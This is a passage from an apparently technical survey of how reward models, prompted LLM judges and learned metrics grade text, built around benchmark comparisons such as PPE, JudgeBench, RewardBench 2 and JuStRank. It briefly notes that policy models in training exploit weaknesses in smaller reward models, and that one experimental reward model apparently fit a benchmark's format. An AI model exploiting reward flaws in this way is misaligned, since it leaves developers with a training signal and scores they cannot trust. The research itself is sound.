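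A real model's constants aren't arbitrary, though. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested whether these constants carry useful information, using 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four responses per prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They scored all 1,512 responses with six open reward models and kept the top 30% across all prompts. These responses had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

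They then removed each prompt's constant by subtracting the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This can't change the order of responses within a prompt, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The three models trained only on pairs dropped at least about as much as the others. The ratings probably fell because a model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the features that mark a good answer to one prompt also raise scores on others.

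But the constants also reflect much more than quality. On a newer dataset, HelpSteer2, differences between prompts explained essentially none of the variation in human ratings, but 34% to 64% of the variation in the reward models' scores. Two judges prompted to rate on a fixed scale, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, had the same problem, with figures of 46% and 50%.

Pass marks are therefore risky. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose a threshold for each model that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. These thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the other half, which is tolerable, but for five of the six models they kept 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2. Some of this increase may be due to better responses in HelpSteer2, since the two datasets drew their responses from different sources. An evaluator who needs a pass mark has to set it with human ratings from the intended task and check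 it again when the prompts change.

### Comparing systems

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to have every system answer the same prompts. The constants then add the same amount to every system's average and can't affect the ranking. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, did this with 63 systems and 500 prompts, and turned the scores into rankings using means, medians, win rates and a Bradley–Terry model of the systems. These methods don't always agree, as an invented example with two systems shows:

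| Prompt | System A | System B | Predicted preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 98% |
| 2 | −1.5 | −1.0 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Average | 1.57 | 0.53 | 59% |

A has the higher average score because of its large lead on the first prompt, but B has the higher win rate because it wins two of the three prompts. Converting each score difference to a predicted preference before averaging is a compromise, because no single prompt can then contribute more than 100%.

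Medians can be misleading because raising every score on one prompt by the same amount can change which system has the higher median. Here B's median is higher (0.6 against 0.2). If the reward model had scored everything on the second prompt 10 points higher, the medians would be 6.0 for A and 2.0 for B, even though the differences within each prompt would be the same. This shift would not change which system has the higher mean or win rate.

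Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the systems means treating each system as a player and each prompt as a match, then finding one strength per system that best explains all the results. This is most useful when some systems haven't answered every prompt.

Another option is to compare every system with an anchor, a fixed response to each prompt. Gera and colleagues used the responses of an early GPT-4 as anchors for their prompted judges, because comparing all 63 systems with one another would take too many calls. A reward model doesn't need an anchor to save calls, since comparing two scores only takes a subtraction. But an anchor gives the result a stable meaning, such as "preferred to the old model on 70% of prompts", which doesn't change when a new system joins the comparison. If every system easily beats the anchor, however, the win rates are all close to 100% and hardly distinguish the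 systems.

Evaluators can also normalize the scores for each prompt by subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread. On shared prompts, subtracting the mean doesn't change the ranking by average score, but dividing by the spread keeps a prompt with widely spread scores, like the first one in the table, from dominating the average. The HelpSteer results suggest using the unnormalized scores when choosing responses across prompts.

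### Training on ratings instead of pairs

If developers have ratings, they can fix the zero point by training the model to predict each rating, using the squared error, (score − rating)², as the loss. Suppose people rated two responses 4 and 3, and the model scores them 3.5 and 2.5. Each squared error is 0.25. Adding 5 to both scores raises each error to 20.25 but doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss.

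NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (2024) uses this method. Its reward head outputs a score for each of the five qualities that people rated: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. ArmoRM does the same for attributes from several datasets, and evaluators can use either a combined score or a single attribute. For example, *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) uses ArmoRM's helpfulness and honesty scores separately. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) argues that predicting several attributes helps to separate real helpfulness from irrelevant features such as length. This is plausible because raters who can record an answer's length separately have less reason to let it affect their helpfulness rating.

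To test what ratings add, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a small Qwen3 model on the same HelpSteer responses. One learned the actual ratings, and the other learned only how the four responses to each prompt differed. The second was slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%). But when each version selected the top 30% of responses across prompts, the first version's selection had an average human rating 0.12 points higher. A benchmark that only compares responses to the same prompt would have favored the version that was worse at selecting across prompts.

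Ratings and preferences can also be combined. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) starts with a model trained on helpfulness ratings, which scores 93.0 on RewardBench, and trains it further on newly collected preferences. This raised the score to 93.7, while training instead on pairs derived from the old ratings gave 92.9. According to the paper, these results indicate that the two kinds of label contain complementary information. The evidence is thin, because a repeat of the successful run scored 93.3.

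A single number also can't show how sure the model is. As with expected ratings, a response that is certain to deserve a 3 gets the same score as one that is equally likely to deserve a 1 or a 5, although only the first is certain to beat a response that deserves a 2. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) therefore trains models to output a probability for each of several ordered ratings. These resemble the rating probabilities of a prompted judge, except that the model learns them from about 130,000 examples of preference data.

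For mathematics and code, developers often train reward models on correctness instead of preference. An outcome reward model learns from solutions labelled correct or incorrect and outputs the probability that a solution is correct. A process reward model does the same for each step of the reasoning. In principle, these probabilities mean the same thing for every prompt, but training requires correctness labels, which aren't available for most writing tasks.

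### Reward models that write a verdict

A generative reward model keeps the layer that predicts words and learns to write its judgment. In the simplest version, *Generative Verifiers* (2024) trains a model to answer yes or no when asked whether a solution is correct, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. This is the verdict probability from the previous section, but from a model trained to give the verdict. The model can also write out its reasoning first, in which case the score is the average probability of "yes" over several attempts.

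DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and J1, all from 2025, reason before giving a verdict. DeepSeek-GRM writes criteria for each prompt, critiques the responses and then scores them. All three were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its final verdict matches the label, so nobody has to write reasoning for it to copy.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives the full recipe for a model of this kind. The reward model receives a conversation and two responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and writes three numbers: a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each response, and a ranking from 1 (the first is far superior) to 6 (the second is far superior). During training, it earns

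R = −10 × (1 if the format is wrong, otherwise 0) − |error in score 1| − |error in score 2| − |error in ranking|

where each error is the distance from the human label. If people gave scores of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2, and the model writes 4, 3 and 3, it earns 0 − 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. The model makes eight attempts at each example, and training makes the attempts that earned more likelier. Every pair also appears with the two responses swapped, so that the model can't profit from favoring the first position. Because the scores have to match human ratings, adding a constant to them would lower R.

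A grader that compares two responses at a time would need 120 comparisons to cover every pair in a group of 16. NVIDIA instead arranges the responses in a circle and compares each only with its two neighbors, which takes 16 comparisons. Each response comes first in one comparison and second in the other, to reduce the effect of position. Its final score is the average over the two comparisons. When two responses get the same helpfulness score, the ranking breaks the tie. For example, if both score 4 and the ranking is 2, the software adds 1.5 to the first score and subtracts 1.5 from the second. A response's final score can still depend on which neighbors it gets, but the individual scores reduce this effect because they refer to a fixed scale and not only to the neighboring response.

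The largest open reward model of 2026 works in the same way. NVIDIA released the 550-billion-parameter model in June with its Nemotron 3 Ultra model. According to the *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report*, it is this large because the models in training became more likely to exploit weaknesses in a smaller reward model as they grew more capable. This version also accepts written principles. An example in the model card pairs two answers to a question about the weather in Los Angeles with the principle that a response should state that it has no access to real-time data (NVIDIA, 2026). Without a principle, the reward model judges general helpfulness.

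### Whose preferences the number contains

Labels described as human preferences can come from very different sources. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists the sources for a dozen or so benchmarks, which include the majority vote of several raters, one person's choice, counts of upvotes on social media, and checks of whether an answer is correct. Developers train reward models on the same kinds of label, and a model trained on upvotes learns to predict what gets upvotes. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on users' reactions in real chatbot conversations instead of on pairs of texts.

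The strongest open scalar reward models come from Skywork, a Chinese AI company. Its Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was released in July 2025. A year later it was still near the top of a comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026), and in September 2026 *PoEM* used it as the main large reward model. It has only 8 billion parameters and was trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. Liu, Zeng and colleagues attribute its performance to its training data (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025).

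The researchers collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. The first stage produced about a million pairs over eight rounds. In each round, people checked some pairs by hand, using search engines for facts and running code where needed. The researchers then trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong, and retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, using related human decisions in the prompt as examples.

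The second stage was automated. A pair could stay if its existing label matched the preference of the best reward model so far. Otherwise, the decision was based on the language models' judgments. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, filtered the data further. Automation makes it feasible to process tens of millions of pairs, but it can't catch errors shared by the original label and the reward models.

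The human part seems to matter most. In a test on the first round of data, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. How the people worked was important too:

| What the human raters had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and a guideline for judging it | 1.1 |
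| Also search engines and other tools | 3.2 |

So under the rules Skywork wrote, the most valuable labels were closer to researched decisions about the better response than to spontaneous preferences.

Outsiders can't check the data because Skywork hasn't released it. Zhilin Wang, the lead author of NVIDIA's competing HelpSteer datasets, tested the models instead in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025). Questions in one part of the JudgeBench benchmark include an instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Removing this instruction and the repeated letters shouldn't change which answer is right. Most Skywork models lost about 5 points when they were removed, but an experimental version trained on all 40 million pairs lost 13.6, which suggests that it had learned the benchmark's format. Out of 154 questions, the experimental version lost about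 21 correct answers and the standard 8-billion-parameter model lost about 7. This is a reason to distrust the experimental version's scores, but it isn't strong evidence against the standard model.

Reward models trained on the same preferences also produce similar scores. *PoEM* tried to predict how the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored different responses to the same prompt, using the scores of other reward models. The best of five smaller Skywork models, all trained on the same data, explained 84% of the variation, while the best of nine models from other groups explained 43%. At least four of those nine were also worse at grading than the Skywork models, so the data may not account for the whole gap. Still, scores from two reward models in the same family are a poor substitute for two independent measurements. The problem isn't limited to one company. Liu and colleagues found that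 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

### What still separates a reward model from a prompted judge

Reasoning, written criteria and numerical scores no longer distinguish reward models from prompted judges. NVIDIA's reward model takes instructions much as a prompted judge does. Conversely, a prompted judge can supply the reward for training. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines a prompted judge's overall score, its marks on a list of criteria and the results of automatic checks into a single reward, without changing the judge. Prompted judges also produced many of the preference labels used to train Skywork's scalar reward models.

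The remaining differences are in training and in where the standard of quality comes from. A prompted judge has had general training, often including RLHF, but none specifically for grading, and the evaluator states the standard in the prompt. A scalar reward model's standard is in its weights, so an evaluator who disagrees with how it weighs brevity against detail has to retrain it or choose another model. Generative reward models that accept principles are in between, because the prompt can change the criteria but training still affects how the model applies them.

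The labels matter more here than the training method. *RRC* (2026) trains both a scalar and a generative reward model on the same human choices from HelpSteer3, a set of about 40,000 labelled comparisons, so both models apply the same standard in different forms.

Gehrmann adds that a developer's reward model usually reflects company policy, such as which requests a language model should refuse, as well as the quality of the text. A refusal may get a high score from one company's reward model and a low score from another's, even when both work as intended. This makes it harder to use another developer's reward model as a neutral grader, and Gehrmann questions whether general benchmarks can compare such models.

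### Learned metrics

Translation researchers were training models on human judgments years before reward models became common. BLEURT, from 2020, takes a reference and a candidate text and predicts the rating a person would give. COMET also takes the original sentence, and a version called CometKiwi needs no reference. CometKiwi has about 550 million parameters, a thousandth of the size of NVIDIA's largest reward model. Like a reward model trained on ratings, each of these models has a pretrained backbone and a small layer that outputs a number, and is trained to fit human judgments.

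Learned metrics and reward models differ mainly in scope. A learned metric grades output from one task, often for a single quality that its developers can define in a way other organizations can use. A reward model has to score a poem, an answer to a tax question and a refusal with the same weights. Learned metrics also usually aim for a score that is meaningful for a single text, whereas reward-model research has concentrated on choosing between two texts. The division isn't strict, since researchers used the learned metric BLEURT as a reward for training translation systems in 2021, a year after it appeared.

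To measure how separate metrics research is from reward-model research, Gehrmann examined the citations in up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, about 10,000 citations per field and year. A citation counted as going to metrics research if the cited paper's title or abstract contained "metric", and to reward-model research if it contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy". Fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to their own field, compared with 15% to 20% for metrics papers.

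Keywords are a crude way to sort papers, since "metric" appears in many abstracts that have nothing to do with grading text, and a paper on a grader may use none of the chosen words. The low figure for citations between the fields is still convincing, because stray matches would tend to raise it. Gehrmann's history of the field also lists specific omissions in earlier papers. The 2020 work that popularized RLHF for summaries compared human preferences with ROUGE but not with existing metrics of meaning, and the InstructGPT paper two years later cited none of the earlier research on reinforcement learning for text generation.

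## On general chat answers, do reward models agree with people as well as prompted judges do?

The best reward models of 2024 agreed with people about ordinary chat answers almost as often as the best prompted judges did. The main evidence is Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). It contains 16,038 votes that 6,120 people cast on Chatbot Arena, each comparing answers from two of 20 chat models. A reward model or judge is right if it prefers the same answer as the voter. The researchers left out votes for a tie.

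The second part of PPE doesn't use voters. It takes questions with checkable solutions, on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. The table shows how often some of the graders matched the voter in the first part and found the correct answer in the second. Guessing would score 50% on both. PPE reuses the judge prompts of two older benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

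| Grader | Type | Matches the voter | Finds the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard prompt | judge | 67.7% | not given |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard prompt | judge | 67.3% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval prompt | judge | 65.3% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Arena-Hard prompt | judge | 64.3% | 63% |
| Athene-RM-70B | reward model | 66.6% | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | reward model | 64.6% | 62% |
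| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | reward model | 62.4% | 61% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | reward model | 59.1% | 64% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | reward model | 56.6% | 56% |
| Always choose the longer answer | simple rule | 59.8% | 46% |

### Agreement with voters

GPT-4o agreed with voters only about one percentage point more often than Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model. Each vote is one anonymous person's choice, so even a grader that perfectly predicted the majority's preference would disagree with many votes, which helps explain why both agreement rates look low.

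Athene-RM-70B was unusually good for a reward model, though. The 13 reward models in the comparison scored between 56.6% and 66.6%, and five of them did worse than the rule of always choosing the longer answer. No prompted judge scored below 62.5%. Picking a well-known reward model was therefore riskier than picking a well-known language model and a published prompt. Four people worked on both PPE and the Athene models, and they may have trained the models with this kind of vote in mind.

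The judges' lead depended on the type of prompt. On mathematical prompts, GPT-4o agreed with voters 72.6% of the time and Athene-RM-70B 68.6%, but on coding prompts the two were less than a percentage point apart. When the voter had preferred the shorter answer, GPT-4o agreed with the voter 52.7% of the time and Athene-RM-70B 55.8%, so neither did much better than guessing.

### Agreement with the facts

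A voter may prefer a wrong answer because it is clear and friendly, so a grader can predict votes well without being good at finding mistakes. The OffsetBias reward model, by contrast, matched voters less often than the longer-answer rule did, but it found the correct answer 64% of the time, more often than any other reward model except Athene-RM-70B.

The prompt affected the judges' results on correctness more than their agreement with voters. When the researchers switched from the Arena-Hard prompt to the AlpacaEval prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost two points of agreement with voters and nine points on correctness. The Arena-Hard prompt instructs the judge to work out its own answer before comparing the two responses, while the AlpacaEval prompt instructs it to choose straight away. With the Arena-Hard prompt, Claude and Athene-RM-70B had nearly equal averages, but Claude scored higher in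 mathematics (86% against 79%) and lower in coding (54% against 68%).

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) made the task harder. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept 350 pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. Since the same model wrote both, a grader can't rely on differences in style. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each grader got right. All the judges used the Arena-Hard prompt.

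| Grader | Type | All 350 pairs | Coding (42 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | reasoning judge | 80.9 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning judge | 73.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | judge | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | reward model | 64.3 | 50.0 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | reward model | 63.4 | 50.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | reward model | 62.3 | 50.0 |
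| GPT-4o | judge | 56.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | judge | 40.9 | 33.3 |

Reward models did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and better than GPT-4o, but judges that reason at length before giving a verdict did far better than any of them. In coding, four of the five reward models Tan and colleagues tested scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing, while o3-mini got every pair right.

But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges. Tan and colleagues ran each judge twice, with the two answers in opposite orders, and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that guessed at random would pick the right answer in both orders only 25% of the time. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order doesn't affect its verdict, and random scores would be right 50% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B's 40.9% is therefore better than guessing, and part of its gap to the Skywork reward model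 with the same backbone comes from the counting rule. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences between legal answers, averages the results from the two orders instead, so guessing gives 50% for both judges and reward models.

The pairs are also hardest for the model that wrote them. On a second set of 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%, so it was the better judge on that set.

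### RewardBench and its successor

Developers have most often compared reward models on *RewardBench* (2024), which consists of pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Reward models clearly outscore prompted judges on it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists published scores of 93.8 for the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, compared with 86.7 for GPT-4o and 84.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as prompted judges.

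The order reverses on PPE's votes, where the same Skywork model ranks last among the graders. One reason is that many of RewardBench's rejected answers contain a definite fault, such as a bug in a program, while a voter on Chatbot Arena usually chooses between two decent answers. Another is that developers compete on RewardBench, and Gera and colleagues suspect that some newer reward models fit its examples too closely.

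*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to the original RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts are requests from real users that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In five of its six areas, a grader has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth area, Ties, contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The grader has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and it gets extra credit if the gap between the two groups is larger than the differences among the correct answers.

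Scores fell sharply, with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B dropping from 93.8 to 75.8. The table compares the best reward model with two general models that Malik and colleagues used as judges.

| Area | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
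| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

Skywork, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, beat two of the leading general models of mid-2025, even though Malik and colleagues tried two prompts on each judge and reported the better result. LMUnit, which Contextual AI trained specifically for grading, came second with 82.1. Much of Skywork's lead over Gemini comes from Focus, and without that area it shrinks from 4.6 points to 2.0. The researchers made the bad answers in Focus by having a model slightly rewrite the user's request and then answer the altered version, so the answers are fluent but off the point. Gemini was 12 points ahead in mathematics.

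None of this measures agreement with people's taste. The researchers labeled factual accuracy with two language models, keeping only the answers on which both agreed, and used small programs to check whether answers followed precise instructions. A high safety score means the grader's choices match a particular set of rules about when a model should refuse. So a high RewardBench 2 score is evidence that a grader can find definite faults, but PPE's votes are better evidence of which answers users will like.

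### Questions the judge can't answer

A judge that can't solve a problem has trouble recognizing a correct solution. When Tan and colleagues had models answer the JudgeBench questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 64.6% right as a solver and 64.3% as a judge, and GPT-4o got 54.6% and 56.6%. The two scores differed more within individual subjects. GPT-4o got 75.0% judging mathematics and 58.9% solving it, but 59.5% judging coding problems and 73.8% solving them.

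*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test using human experts. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, each with a reference answer. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after correcting 15 reference answers that were wrong or inconsistent. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 14% of answers without a clear decision.

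The judges then picked the correct answer in each of 604 pairs. They had also answered the questions themselves, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had got right from those it had got wrong. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the judges and the experts. "Own" means the judge received its own earlier answer as the reference, and "expert" means it received the human-written one.

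| Judge | Question it got right, no reference | Right, expert reference | Question it got wrong, no reference | Wrong, own reference | Wrong, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, the judges agreed well with experts only on questions they could answer. On questions it couldn't answer, Phi-4 did slightly worse than chance. Giving GPT-4o a wrong reference that it had written itself lowered its agreement further, while an expert reference raised it from 0.30 to 0.83. Even the small Qwen model, when given expert references, matched or beat GPT-4o without them.

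Part of this gain is automatic, because the human graders saw the same references and were instructed to treat them as correct. A judge that copies the reference's conclusion will therefore agree with the graders, even if it can't work out the answer itself. This doesn't make references less useful, but the figures overstate how much better the judges became at recognizing correct answers.

The reference can also come from a model. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its verified answers worked almost as well as the experts'. When judges marked single answers as correct or incorrect, their average kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.69 with the experts' answers. With deliberately wrong references, it was 0.21. Checking a model's answers is usually quicker than writing new ones, and Krumdick and colleagues recommend checking as a minimum.

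Krumdick and colleagues also ran five of the highest-ranked reward models from RewardBench on the same 604 pairs. The models' kappas ranged from 0.24 to 0.44, or an accuracy of roughly 62% to 72%. METEOR, a word-overlap metric that compares each answer with the reference, reached 0.28. GPT-4o answered about 70% of the questions correctly, so over all pairs its agreement without a reference is probably well above that of the best reward model. The researchers didn't split the reward models' results by difficulty, so it isn't clear whether reward models or prompted judges are better on the questions GPT-4o couldn't answer. But an evaluator can easily add a reference to a judge's prompt, whereas these reward models scored only the question and the answer.

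### Ranking whole systems

Many evaluators only want to know which system is best, and reward models and judges were again close on this task. For JuStRank, Gera and colleagues collected answers from 63 systems to 500 difficult prompts and graded them all with eight reward models and ten general language models. They compared each grader's ranking of the systems with Chatbot Arena's ranking for difficult English prompts.

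The language models graded responses in four formats: giving a score from 0 to 100, choosing one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", answering yes or no to whether the response was good (with the probability of "yes" as the score), or comparing the response with an early GPT-4's answer. The table shows some of the ten best graders, each with its best format.

| Grader | Format | Kendall correlation with Arena ranking |
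|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | five labels | 0.83 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | reward model | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | comparison with GPT-4 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | score from 0 to 100 | 0.81 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | reward model | 0.80 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | reward model | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | probability of "yes" | 0.78 |

A difference of 0.01 means that fewer than ten pairs of systems, out of well over a thousand, are ranked in a different order. The top of the table is effectively tied, even though the reward models are at most about a tenth the size of Qwen2.5-72B. The judges also had more chances to do well. Gera and colleagues turned scores into rankings in four ways, and the table shows the best of 16 results for each language model but the best of four for each reward model.

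The format of the judge's verdict mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Written scores and labels produced significantly better rankings than yes-or-no probabilities or comparisons with GPT-4's answers, although GPT-4o did best with comparisons. Probabilities help mostly by breaking ties between single answers, and ties matter little once an evaluator averages 500 scores. Most of the yes-or-no probabilities were very close to 0 or 1, so many answers differed only slightly and the ranking depended heavily on how the researchers combined the probabilities.

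The Arena ranking comes from different prompts than the 500 the graders worked on. Gera and colleagues assume the two sets are similar enough, but some of the remaining disagreement may come from the prompts rather than the graders.

### How random errors and biased errors affect a ranking

A grader that is often wrong about single answers can still rank systems correctly. Suppose system A gives the better answer to 60 of 100 prompts and system B to the other 40, and a grader errs at random on 30% of the comparisons. It wrongly gives B 18 of A's 60 wins, and it wrongly gives A 12 of B's 40. A therefore appears to win 42 + 12 = 54 comparisons and still leads. In general, if A truly wins a share p and the grader's error rate is e,

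apparent win rate = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

As long as e is below 50%, the better system stays ahead on average, but its lead shrinks. Here it falls from 20 points to 8, so the evaluator needs about six times as many prompts to be equally sure of the order. A would come out ahead about 75% of the time with 100 prompts and about 96% of the time with 500.

Now suppose another grader also makes 30 errors but favors B's style, so that 24 of them go against A and only 6 against B. A then appears to win 36 + 6 = 42 comparisons, which puts B ahead. A much weaker bias would also reverse the order. Random errors already turn 18 of A's wins into losses, and if 21 of the 30 errors go against A, it appears to win only 48. Both graders are right on 70% of single comparisons, so a benchmark that measures this accuracy would give them the same score.

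PPE contains real cases of both kinds, because Frick and colleagues also had each grader rank the 20 chat models:

| Grader | Matches the voter | Kendall correlation with people's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Arena-Hard prompt | 65.7% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard prompt | 67.7% | 0.86 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.84 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval prompt | 65.3% | 0.72 |
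| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.56 |
| Always choose the longer answer | 59.8% | 0.29 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was the worst at grading single answers but the best reward model at ranking systems, so its many errors must have been spread fairly evenly over the 20 systems. The rule of picking the longer answer was right more often, but its errors all favor wordy systems, and its ranking was nearly useless. The prompt also affected how well judges ranked systems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.88 with the Arena-Hard prompt.

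The best judges ranked systems somewhat better than the best reward models on PPE, and the two did equally well on JuStRank. The gap on PPE (0.91 versus 0.84) amounts to only six pairs of systems out of 190, so the two benchmarks don't really conflict.

### Decisiveness and bias toward particular systems

Gera and colleagues found that many judges push win rates away from 50%, whereas random errors would pull them toward it. Where people preferred one system's answers about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B often preferred them more than 90% of the time. The researchers call this decisiveness and measure it by fitting a curve (the cumulative beta distribution) that converts people's win rates into the grader's. The curve has one parameter, α, which leaves win rates unchanged at 1 and pushes them toward 0% or 100% at higher values. With α = 2, for example, 60% becomes 65% and 80% becomes 90%.

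One possible cause is that a judge has one set of preferences, whereas the votes come from many people. If 80% of people prefer A's answer on every prompt, a judge that always follows the majority will give A every win. Judges may also recognize strong systems by shortcuts such as their typical style. Gera and colleagues can't determine which explanation is right. Judges were most decisive when they chose from the five labels, while yes-or-no probabilities didn't have this effect and sometimes had the opposite one.

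Decisiveness helps with ranking because a larger gap between two systems takes fewer prompts to detect. But it would mislead anyone who read the win rate as the share of users who will prefer a system.

Bias toward particular systems is more harmful. Gera and colleagues measured it by averaging the difference between a grader's win rates and people's for each system, after removing the effect of decisiveness. Most graders overrated Athene-70B, a chat model that shares its name with the reward model, and many ranked it first. Most also underrated a GPT-4 version from June 2023, which people ranked 27th and the graders ranked 38th at the median. Using several graders wouldn't correct an error that most of them share. Some judges also favored the system that used their own language model, but not consistently.

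Across the graders, ranking quality had a correlation of 0.55 with decisiveness and −0.56 with the size of these biases. Decisiveness and bias size were almost uncorrelated (−0.07). An evaluator choosing a grader to rank systems should therefore check how its errors differ from system to system, which requires human votes on several systems and not just a set of good and bad answers.

### Reasoning judges and newer reward models

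Most of these graders are old. The newest judges in PPE and JuStRank date from 2024, and those in the RewardBench 2 paper from 2025. The benchmarks are still in use, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tests new reward models on PPE's votes, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. But new papers often still use older judges for comparison. *CAMEL* (2026), for example, compares its reward model with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Beating those two is little evidence that a reward model would beat a judge that reasons at length, because o3-mini was far ahead of both on JudgeBench.

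A more recent comparison covers research-level mathematics. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, asked mathematicians for difficult problems and collected nine model-written solutions to each, four correct and five incorrect. People checked both the final answers and the reasoning. Each grader scored the solutions without knowing the answer. The table shows each grader's AUC, where guessing would score 0.50.

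| Grader | Type | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | judge | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | judge | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-GenRM | generative reward model | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B-GenRM | generative reward model | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | scalar reward model | 0.34 |
| AceMath-RM-72B | scalar reward model | 0.21 |

Qwen3-235B did about equally well as a prompted judge and as the backbone of NVIDIA's generative reward model, so the extra training on preferences didn't help here. The setup may have lowered the reward model's results, because it takes two responses and the researchers used meaningless text as the second. They also averaged 64 runs of every judge and generative reward model, which few evaluators could do routinely.

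The two scalar reward models did much worse than guessing. An AUC of 0.21 means that they usually scored the wrong solution higher, whereas problems that were merely too hard for them would have produced an AUC near 0.50. Whatever they had learned to associate with good solutions to easier problems must have been more common in the wrong solutions here. Both models specialize in mathematics and are older than the judges, so this isn't a fair test of current scalar reward models in general.

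Newer judges also do well at ranking systems when the questions have right answers. Remeli and Hardt, in *Correct Looks Better*, gave five judges, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3, pairs of answers from five benchmarks and asked only which was better. They ranked the systems by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the preferences, and the ranking's Kendall correlation with the systems' true accuracy was above 0.79 on every benchmark. In about 60% of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, and the judges relied on superficial features. These pairs alone still gave a correlation of 0.68, so answers that look better tend to come from systems that are right more often. The study included no reward models.

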